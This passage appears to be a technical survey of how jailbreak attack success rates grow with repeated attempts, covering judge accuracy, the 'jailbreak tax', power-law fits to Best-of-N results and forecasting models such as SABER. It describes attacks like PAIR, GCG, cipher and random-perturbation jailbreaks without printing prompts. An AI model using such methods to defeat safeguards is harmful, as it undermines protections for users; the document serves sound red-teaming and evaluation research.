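When a run stops early, nobody can find out what a different judge would have recorded, because the later outputs don't exist. Marco Biroli avoided this problem in *Escaping Alignment* by generating outputs for 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests, even after one had succeeded. Two judges then scored the same 4 million outputs from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian, a small safety model, flagged 4.4% of them, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%.

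In a blind audit of 500 outputs, human labels agreed with 14% of Granite's flags, 79% of HarmBench's, and 88% of the flags the two judges shared. HarmBench was much more precise, but it missed more harmful outputs. Of those that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%.

Both judges may have missed most of the harmful outputs. The audit checked 96 outputs that neither judge had flagged and found that 3 were harmful. If that rate held for all 3.8 million unflagged outputs, about 119,000 of them would be harmful, compared with roughly 29,000 of the flagged outputs. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three harmful outputs, but it is a reason not to assume that the stricter judge gives the true curve.

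Granite's mistakes had the largest effect on the hardest requests. On the 20 requests that broke least often, the audit confirmed only 2 of 97 outputs that Granite alone had flagged. Granite alone flagged about 1.4% of outputs for those requests. At that rate, a request has an even chance of being falsely counted as broken within about 50 attempts.

Biroli repeated the analysis with each judge's labels and with labels that required both judges to agree. The curve kept its general shape. On logarithmic axes, the share of requests still unbroken fell increasingly steeply under both judges. With all three sets of labels, a formula fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted the results up to 10,000 attempts well.

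The absolute levels depended on the judge. A typical request was about 30 times less likely to break on a single attempt under HarmBench than under Granite. A correlation between two of the formula's parameters also changed sign. The number of requests that never broke in 10,000 attempts was 0 under Granite, 5 under HarmBench, and 39, about a tenth of the test set, when both judges had to agree.

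### Answers that comply but are wrong

Even a perfect judge of compliance leaves open whether the answer is any good. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this by instructing or training models to refuse math or biology, or by rewording math problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

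(normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / normal accuracy.

The second term includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not add to the tax.

Without restrictions, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. PAIR reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. For an attack like this, the "complied" curve could reach 100% while the "correct" curve never gets far above 8%. Part of the loss may come from PAIR's rewriting, which can change details that the problem depends on. Filling the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but it succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one setup. Across attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between success rate and loss of accuracy.

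On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the reworded math problems because of its own safety training, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped by at most 26% across the attacks.

Newer models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting. Opus lost only 2% under the strongest attack. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable.

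Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Differences in method may explain this. Most of the newer study's jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding. Its researchers also used multiple-choice benchmarks, tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. For strong models, the "complied" and "useful" curves are therefore probably close together on factual questions and further apart on long tasks.

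Repetition makes usefulness harder to measure. If an attacker collects 100 answers and one is right, that counts as a success on a curve that measures whether at least one answer is correct. But the attacker gains much less if they can't tell which answer is right.

### Comparing figures from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The figures must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which rules out comparing one attempt with 392, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee accuracy. If the true success rate is α, the judge flags a share TPR of real successes and a share FPR of failures, so that for a single attempt

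expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In the paper's example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of successes and 16% of failures on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. Judging errors can also vary between models in practice. In an earlier study cited in the paper, two judges frequently mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

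Studies that publish ASRs often differ in more than the judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* cites two attacks with reported ASRs of 82.2% and 88.0%. Both studies used GPT-4 as judge, but they used different requests, target models and procedures, so the second attack may not be stronger. When the project rebuilt 30 attacks and ran them under their original conditions, the ASRs averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Larger errors in both directions may cancel out in that average, but it suggests that many ASRs are reproducible if the conditions match.

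The project then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and GPT-4o as judge. On GPT-5.1, the ASR ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. Judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a range that wide, but they might explain smaller gaps, since GPT-4o may misjudge some attacks' outputs more often than others'. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack, which would let readers check whether its errors differ between attacks.

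## Repeated attempts: why success rises as it does

Even with a perfect judge, curves for repeated attempts would differ greatly in shape. On some test sets, attacks succeed on almost every request within a few hundred attempts, while on others the success rate is still rising slowly after 10,000. The shape depends on how the chance of success varies from one request to the next.

### One request

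Suppose that every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. This p is the per-prompt success probability. As with a judge's false flags, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one break reaches 50% at 69 attempts, 95% at 299 and 99% at 459. When p is small, reaching 50% takes about 0.7/p attempts, so a request with a tenth of the p needs about ten times as many.

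### Averaging over requests

Each request in a test set has its own p, and the expected ASR is the average of the individual chances:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N],

where E stands for the average over requests. At N = 1 this is just the average p. At larger N, it depends on how p is distributed, so two defenses with the same ASR@1 can have very different curves.

The table shows three hypothetical defenses, each with an ASR@1 of 1%. With the first, every request has p = 1%. With the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. With the third, p is spread evenly between 0 and 2% across requests.

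| Attempts | All requests at 1% | One in a hundred always breaks | Even spread from 0 to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 57% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 99.5% |

All three would look equally strong in a test with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, the first has an ASR of 63%, while the second is still at 1%. These are the highest and lowest values possible at 100 attempts when ASR@1 is 1%, because for a given ASR@1, ASR@N is highest when all values of p are equal and can never fall below ASR@1.

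*The Great Pretender* measures how often an attack succeeds in all k trials, which has expected value E[p^k]. This measure reverses the ranking of the first two defenses. At k = 2, it is 0.01% for the first and 1% for the second. The second defense is therefore weaker against an attacker who wants a prompt that works every time, even though the first is weaker against one who needs a single answer and can retry.

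### The Best-of-N measurements

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues measured curves of this kind by sending models each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with new random changes to its letters and capitalization on every attempt. They smoothed the curves by resampling the recorded attempts in random order and averaging 100 simulated runs. The models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the shapes of the curves still need explaining.

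| Model | 50 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 11% | 30% | 50% |

The same requests, sent once without changes, had an ASR of 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also reached 52% against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. It reached 94% on Llama 3.1 8B without that defense.

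These curves show that some requests are harder to break than others. If all were equally hard, an ASR of 34% after 50 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would imply more than 99.9% after 1,000, but the measured figure was 63%. Most of the requests that broke early must have been much easier than the ones that remained.

Hughes and colleagues compared their attack's random variations with plain resampling, which sends the same unchanged request repeatedly. They ran 500 attempts at temperature 1 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words). On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the random variations had an ASR about 3.5 times as high as resampling. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one ratio was 22 and the other 3.5, but it is unclear which is which because the paper's text appears to swap the two models' results. At temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, resampling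 gained almost nothing except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The random variations still worked, although their ASR after 10,000 attempts was 0.7 to 28 percentage points lower than at temperature 1, depending on the model.

Plain resampling does worse because it tests only one wording, so p is that wording's success rate, which may be practically zero. With a new variation each time, p is an average over many wordings, and a few good ones can raise it. Some wordings seem to be much better than others. Prompts that had worked once worked again between 15% and 46% of the time when the researchers sent them again, depending on the model. The rate was 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though half the requests had needed more than about 250 attempts to break.

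### How exponentials add up to a power law

Hughes and colleagues plotted −log(ASR) against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and got nearly straight lines for most models. A straight line on these axes represents a power law, y = a·x^(−b), where the intercept a sets the line's height and the exponent b sets its steepness.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the power law as an average over many requests. For a single request, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is eventually faster than any power law. But an average of many exponentials can follow a power law if enough requests have p close to zero.

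With the third invented defense, for example, the share of unbroken requests falls from 5% to 0.5% between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Ten times the budget leaves a tenth as many requests unbroken, which is a power law with exponent 1, even though each request's own chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

The general condition concerns the density of p, meaning how thickly the requests are packed around each value. Near p = 0, the density must behave like C·p^(b−1) for some positive constants C and b. The derivation has three steps:

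1. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). Requests with larger p contribute almost nothing once N is large, because nearly all of them have broken.
2. The unbroken share is therefore close to the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pN) over p.
3. Substituting u = pN takes N out of the integral and leaves C·Γ(b)·N^(−b), where Γ(b) is the gamma function, a fixed number for any given b.

After N attempts, almost all requests with p far above 1/N have broken and almost all those with p far below 1/N have survived, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. As N grows, this threshold moves toward zero, and the unbroken share falls only as fast as the number of requests below the threshold. If b is 0.4, ten times the budget reduces the unbroken share by a factor of about 2.5.

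An even spread down to zero gives b = 1. When b is less than 1, requests are packed more densely near zero and the curve falls more slowly. If no request has p below some positive minimum, the curve eventually becomes exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions an average that follows a power law at large N implies a density of this form.

They checked the theory on the Best-of-N data and on earlier results from Pythia, a family of small language models, for 128 mathematics problems. In both cases they report exponential curves for individual items and distributions of p with enough weight near zero. The mathematics data are the better test because the models made 10,000 attempts at every problem. The Best-of-N runs stopped once a request succeeded, so most requests have only one or a few recorded successes. That is enough to estimate roughly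 how hard a request is, but not to establish the shape of its curve.

### The Llama exception

For one model in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke every request within the budget, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the decline. This appears to conflict with the 94% attack success rate that Hughes and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter Llama. Human reviewers overturned some of the judge's flags in that study, so both results could be correct if Schaeffer and colleagues used the flags from before the review.

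The explanation may be right anyway, because something similar should eventually happen on any finite test set that the attack can break completely. One request has the smallest p, and once nearly all the others have broken, the average follows that request's exponential. *Escaping Alignment* observed this when testing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the more lenient of its two judges, the curve turned exponential between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and it turned sooner on random subsets with fewer requests. With the stricter judge, the turn would come at about 20,000 attempts according to the paper's fitted model, which is beyond the end of the experiment. A sudden acceleration at the end of a curve may therefore mean only that the test set has run out of hard requests.

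### What −log(ASR) measures

The theory describes the failure rate, 1 − ASR, but Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* points out that the two are nearly equal only when ASR is close to 1. The table uses natural logarithms.

| ASR | Failure rate | −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.105 |
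| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 |

The exponent depends on whether it is measured for −log(ASR) or for the failure rate. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, −log(ASR) falls with an average exponent of 0.25, while the failure rate falls with an exponent of 0.12. For GPT-4o mini, whose ASR was much higher, the exponents are 0.47 and 0.42. Using 0.25 to describe how fast Gemini's unbroken requests were disappearing would overstate the exponent by a factor of two.

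Gemini 1.5 Pro's ASR never got above 50%, so its curve never reached the range where Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem applies. Its straight line describes the data but is weak evidence about the distribution of p near zero. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the exponent is constant, which matters most for forecasts from fitted curves.

### What the slope says about the defense

The exponent describes how difficulty is spread across the test set. That spread depends on the defense, but also on which requests the testers chose and how they attacked.

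Removing the hardest twentieth of the requests, those with p below 0.1%, from the third invented defense's test set makes the defense appear to fail rapidly instead of gradually, even though the model and the attack are unchanged. At 1,000 attempts, the ASR rises from 95% to 98%. At 10,000, the expected unbroken share falls from 0.5% to less than one in a million, because the curve is now exponential.

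Conversely, a real improvement may leave the slope unchanged. If a new defense divides every small p by ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same ASR. On a logarithmic budget axis, the curve shifts to the right without changing shape, so the power law keeps its exponent and gets a higher intercept. If the test set and attack have stayed the same, a change in slope means the defense has helped with some requests more than others.

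Hughes and colleagues observed that many models had similar slopes but widely varying intercepts, as one would expect if the slope came largely from the shared requests and attack. However, "similar" slightly overstates the agreement, because the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the text results range from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

Better evidence comes from ranking requests by how many attempts they took to break. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means identical order. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models often matched almost as closely as rankings from the same model. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the requests. Some could also come from the judge, since a request whose answers the judge seldom flags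 would look hard on every model. The model with circuit breakers correlated less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defense changed which requests were hard as well as how hard they were.

The slope also depends on the attack. On every model, random variations gave a steeper line than plain resampling of the same requests. Differences in slope can make two curves cross, as those of TAP and Best-of-N did. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, random variation on GPT-4.1 mini had a lower success rate than an attack called ADV-LLM at first, but a higher one by the 15th attempt.

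Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why power laws appear so often, neither related to safety training. Benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to publish a striking pattern. Both are conjectures, but the first is easy to believe, because a test set built to separate strong models from weak ones should contain some requests that almost never succeed.

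In the fitted model in *Escaping Alignment*, when two defenses have the same typical difficulty, the one with the wider spread of difficulty across requests is weaker at small budgets and stronger at large ones. The paper suggests that a defender may gain by leaving a few requests easy to attack in exchange for making some others extremely hard. This helps only if the hard requests are the dangerous ones, which the ASR does not measure.

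### When attempts are not independent

These formulas all assume that attempts on the same request are independent and share the same p. If the attempts are copies of each other, the number of attempts is meaningless. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that they had counted copies as separate attempts in their own experiments. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers were essentially one attempt repeated. Every answer was genuine, and the researchers saw nothing wrong when they read them.

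They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. After they raised the temperature, the typical share was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low share is a reason to investigate, but it does not always mean an error, because a working filter may return the same refusal every time it blocks a request.

Attempts can also be partly dependent, for example when an attacker samples several answers to each variation. Suppose half of all wordings never work on a request and the other half work 2% of the time, so an average attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% if the attacker uses a new random wording each time, but 43% if they send one random wording 100 times, because there is a 50% chance that the wording never works.

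*Escaping Alignment* calculates the chance that an attack fails when it uses N variations of a request and samples M answers to each. If each answer to a particular variation succeeds with probability q, all M answers fail with probability (1 − q)^M. Averaging this over variations gives the chance that a random variation fails, and raising that average to the power N gives the chance that the whole attack fails. The first few answers to a variation improve the odds of success nearly as much as new variations would, and later ones improve them less. Based on the paper's fitted parameters, returns start to diminish at about 2 answers per variation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 15 for Gemma-2-9B. A curve that counts every answer as one attempt would therefore depend on how the attacker divided the answers among variations.

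An attacker who learns breaks the assumption in a different way, because p changes from one attempt to the next. If attempt j succeeds with probability p_j given that all earlier ones failed, the chance that N attempts all fail is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N).

Suppose that p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt as the attacker learns. The chance of success within ten attempts is 43%, compared with 9.6% if p had stayed at 1%. PAIR, GCG and human attackers all work somewhat like this, because each step builds on earlier ones. A curve from any of these attacks may resemble a power law, but Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation does not explain why. The defender can lower p by suspending the account or by tightening a filter after several suspicious requests.

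The success rate among unbroken requests can fall even if the defender has not done this, because the easier requests tend to break first and drop out. With the third invented defense, 1% of requests break on the first attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the next attempt breaks only about 0.1% of those that remain, although the defense has not changed. To find out whether p is changing, a tester has to make many attempts on a single request, continue after the first success, and compare the success rate early and late in the run.

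## Extrapolating to budgets that were not tested

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that prompt injection attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. These three points are enough to show why forecasting success rates at other budgets is difficult.

If every case had the same 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, the ASR would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures are lower, so some cases must be harder than others. The table compares this model with three others that divide the cases into an easier and a harder group. All four assume independent attempts.

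| Assumed chance of success per attempt | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – | – |
| All cases 4.7% | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 63% of cases 7.5%, the rest immune | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 63% of cases 7.5%, the rest 0.01% | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 86% |
| 59% of cases 7.9%, the rest 0.1% | 4.7% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 85% | 100% |

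The three two-group models all come within about half a percentage point of the measurements. At 10,000 attempts, they predict 63%, 86% and 100%.

Forecasts based on 100 attempts can differ so much because 100 attempts give almost no information about very small probabilities. If an attack on a request has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, there is a 99% chance that all 100 attempts fail, so the results usually can't distinguish that request from an immune one. If N attempts on a request all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability per attempt is about 3/N, which is 3% for 100 attempts. A forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the small probabilities are distributed, and the published methods differ mainly in that assumption.

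### Extending a power law

The simplest method is to fit a formula to the measured curve and extend it. Hughes and colleagues did this with their Best-of-N results, using

−log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b).

GPT-4o's ASR was 49% after 100 attempts and 74% after 1,000, so −log(ASR), using natural logarithms, fell from 0.713 to 0.301. The tenfold increase in budget therefore multiplied −log(ASR) by 0.42. Multiplying by 0.42 again gives 0.127, which corresponds to an ASR of 88% after 10,000 attempts, and the measured ASR was 89%. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the measured ASR for all six models in the earlier table.

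Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were too low for models with a high final ASR. This would happen if the line gets steeper as the budget grows, because a fit to all of the first 1,000 attempts includes the shallow early part.

Errors in percentage points can look small when the ASR is high. If the forecast ASR is 94% and the true ASR is 97%, the error is only three points, but the forecast share of unbroken requests is 6%, twice the true share of 3%. Comparing unbroken shares is better for judging whether a defense holds for the last few requests.

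### SABER's Beta model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a method called SABER, which models the success probabilities themselves. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected unbroken share is then

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)],

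which for large N is close to a constant times N^(−α). The Beta density near zero behaves like p^(α−1), so this is the power law that averaging over requests produces, with exponent α.

To estimate α and β, SABER needs n attempts on every request, continuing after the first success. It counts the successes on each request and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The counts include information that the curve leaves out, because a request that broke 50 times in 100 attempts and one that broke once both count as broken at a budget of 100.

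The version that usually works best starts from the measured ASR at n attempts:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

For example, if 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%.

The SABER paper tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across the twelve combinations, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.

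That baseline is easy to beat because it takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts is predicted never to succeed. It is the second model in the Opus table. In the SABER results for random text variations on GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, the baseline predicted a success rate of 77% at 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%.

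SABER's forecasts were good for a tenfold increase in budget. Five of the twelve combinations had a true ASR above 98%, which left little room for error. On the other seven, SABER's average error was 2.3 points, against 17.2 for the baseline. Its largest error was 6 points, on the same attack and model with the other judge, where it predicted that the attack would fail on 17.5% of requests and the attack failed on 11.4%.

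They also remain fairly accurate with less data. Halving the attempts per request from 100 to 50 raised the average error to 2.3 points. Using only 80 of the requests raised it to 2.1, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

Turning the formula around gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target ASR of τ:

N = n·[(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

This number is very sensitive to α. With 20% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts, reaching an ASR of 95% takes 3,200 attempts if α is 0.4, and about 102,000 if α is 0.2. (The paper says a small α means that risk grows quickly, but under its own formula risk grows slowly.) In three tests with 200 attempts per request, SABER predicted that an ASR of 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions were close, but none of these numbers was more than about two and a half times the 200 attempts already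 tested.

SABER also gives confidence intervals, which reflect uncertainty about α. They depend on the Beta distribution being correct, and it seems not to be for the Opus 4.5 figures. A Beta distribution that matches the first two figures has α of about 1.15 and β of about 23. It predicts an ASR of 85% at 100 attempts, 22 points above the measured 63.0%. An interval around that forecast could be narrow and exclude the measured value.

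### Biroli's five-parameter model

Biroli, in *Escaping Alignment*, starts from a physical analogy in which an attack has to get over a barrier. The chance that one answer to one variation of a request is harmful is

p = e^(−A − h/T),

with a maximum of 1. A is the request's basic resistance, h is an extra barrier that differs from one variation to the next, and T is the temperature. A follows a normal distribution across requests. For each request, h follows an exponential distribution, whose rate also varies between requests. The five parameters are the average and spread of A, the average and spread of the logarithm of that rate, and the correlation between the two.

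When the attacker samples one answer per variation, the curve depends only on each request's average success probability. The logarithm of that probability is approximately normal across requests, so two numbers, the center and spread of the normal distribution, determine the ordinary Best-of-N curve. The model therefore has no more free parameters for this curve than SABER's does. Its other parameters describe what happens when the attacker samples several answers to each variation or when the temperature changes.

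Biroli's distribution differs from a Beta distribution in one important way: its density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, so it has fewer extremely hard requests. The unbroken share therefore has no fixed exponent. When it is plotted against the budget on logarithmic axes, the curve keeps getting steeper, and its slope grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget.

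Biroli found this steepening in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With HarmBench's classifier as judge, the results were as follows.

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Biroli's model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A rising exponent is not by itself evidence against SABER, because the exponent in SABER's Beta formula also rises. It starts near zero and approaches α only once N is much larger than β, which can take thousands of attempts if most requests are hard. In Biroli's model, the exponent never levels off. The better evidence for Biroli's model is that its forecasts from the same data were more accurate.

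He fitted the models to results from 100 variations of each of 400 requests and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 1.23 means the forecast was typically off by 23%.

| Target and judge | Biroli's model | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
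| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

His model also did better on Qwen2.5-3B with Granite as the judge and when both judges had to agree. On the 7B model, the Beta and the power law performed about equally well, so assuming a Beta distribution was not always better than extending the line.

However, these forecasts took a lot of data. Biroli sampled 300 answers for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, while the test being forecast used only 10,000. With 30,000 answers, a tester can directly measure success probabilities much smaller than 1 in 1,000. The experiment is therefore a good test of the formula's shape, but it doesn't show that 100 ordinary attempts per request would give equally accurate forecasts. SABER's test is closer to that situation, though it covers a smaller range.

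The attack was also unusual because it added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which requires access to that model's weights. Biroli checked that his own model also describes the character changes used in Best-of-N, but only up to 100 variations per request.

In another test, he fitted the model to half of the requests and predicted the results for the other half. With HarmBench's classifier, the average error was a factor of 1.09 on the 3B model and 1.16 on the 7B model. With Granite on the 3B model, the average error was a factor of nearly 3, because one or two hard requests determined the end of each half's curve. A distribution that is accurate for requests in general can still be a poor predictor of the results for a particular set of 200.

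The three methods' tests differ too much for a direct ranking by error:

| Method | Assumption | Fitted to | Forecast for | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N power law | −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b) | First 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 4.6 points |
| SABER | Probabilities follow a Beta distribution | 100 attempts per request | 1,000 attempts | 1.66 points |
| Biroli's model | Log of probability is about normal | 100 variations, 300 answers each | 10,000 variations | Factor of 1.04 to 1.23 in unbroken share |

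### Does growth become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack changes the form of the curve. They sampled many answers to the same prompt from Llama and OLMo models, with and without adversarial text produced by GCG or AutoDAN. (They call the added text a prompt injection, but the user adds it to their own request, so the attack is a jailbreak.) Without the added text, the unbroken share after k samples approached a power law,

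C·k^(−ν).

With it, the share fell faster, as

C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk).

The new factor depends on the hardest requests. If every request's chance of breaking is at least some minimum p_min above zero, then μ = −log(1 − p_min). Otherwise, μ is zero and the power law continues. Halder and colleagues explain the change with a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the adversarial text shifts probability toward unsafe answers. If the shift is strong enough, even the safest prompts have some chance of producing an unsafe answer.

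The change would greatly affect forecasts. Suppose that 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and ν is 0.4. A pure power law leaves 3.2% unbroken after 10,000 attempts. With μ = 0.0005, about 0.02% would remain unbroken. Yet at ten attempts, the two formulas differ by just over two percentage points, a gap that a test with a few hundred requests could easily miss.

The attack budget curves of stronger models may not depart from a power law. Halder and colleagues found that the curve stayed close to a power law for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 but bent away from one for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They conclude that the curve's form depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

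Biroli thinks that reported exponential tails come from the size of the test set, the effect that made his own curves turn exponential sooner on smaller sets of requests. Once all but the hardest request have broken, the expected unbroken share for P requests is about

(1 − p_min)^N / P,

which is exponential even if harder requests exist outside the set. The turn comes at around 1/p_min attempts.

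The arithmetic in Biroli's reply applies to all of Halder and colleagues' runs, which also used finite sets of requests. But Biroli tested only random noise and random character changes, and he says his model doesn't describe GCG or AutoDAN, the attacks with which Halder and colleagues found exponential growth. He has shown that a finite test set can produce a tail like theirs, but not that it did so in their experiments.

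His finding about the drifting exponent is even less relevant to their results, because it concerns new variations of a request, while Halder and colleagues sampled many answers to one prompt. Their power law for prompts without adversarial text could hold even if Best-of-N curves keep steepening.

Both explanations predict the pattern across Halder and colleagues' runs, so the pattern doesn't show which is correct. A stronger attack raises the success probability of the hardest request, so the curve becomes exponential at a smaller budget. If the model is stronger, that probability is lower, and the curve may not become exponential until after the last budget tested. An exponential tail would then appear for weak models under strong attacks and be missing elsewhere, whether or not there is a true minimum.

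Judging errors could also produce the tail, because false flags can give every request a minimum chance of counting as broken. This probably happened in Biroli's data, since Granite produced many false flags on the hardest requests. The exponential tail under that judge is therefore weak evidence about the model. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B as judge. Its errors could explain their result only if it made more of them on answers to the adversarial prompts, which is possible but would need checking.

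Adding more requests of the same kind would help distinguish the explanations. As the test set grows, the exponential tail should stay at about the same budget if the hardest requests have a true minimum probability, but move to larger budgets if the tail comes from the size of the set. People would also need to read a sample of the flagged answers to the hardest requests.

### Requests that never broke

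All of these formulas, apart from the models with an immune group in the Opus table, predict that the ASR eventually reaches 100%. The SABER paper describes an extension for requests that no number of attempts would break. If a share π of requests is immune and the rest follow a Beta distribution, the unbroken share becomes

π + (1 − π)·C·N^(−α),

where C is a constant. The ASR then levels off at 1 − π. Statisticians call such a model zero-inflated, because it has extra weight at zero. The problem, as with the Opus figures, is estimating π from a short test.

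In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a fit of this kind to estimate the results of 1,000 attempts per request. They had attacked three open models protected by SAGE, a defense that tells the model to assess each request before answering. The attack disguised 100 requests as code-completion tasks and sampled 100 answers to each.

| Target | Measured at 100 | Fit at 100 | Fit at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
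| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The forecasts for 1,000 attempts are lower than the results measured at 100, which is impossible because the curve can never go down. Zhang and colleagues reported only that the fit failed and drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

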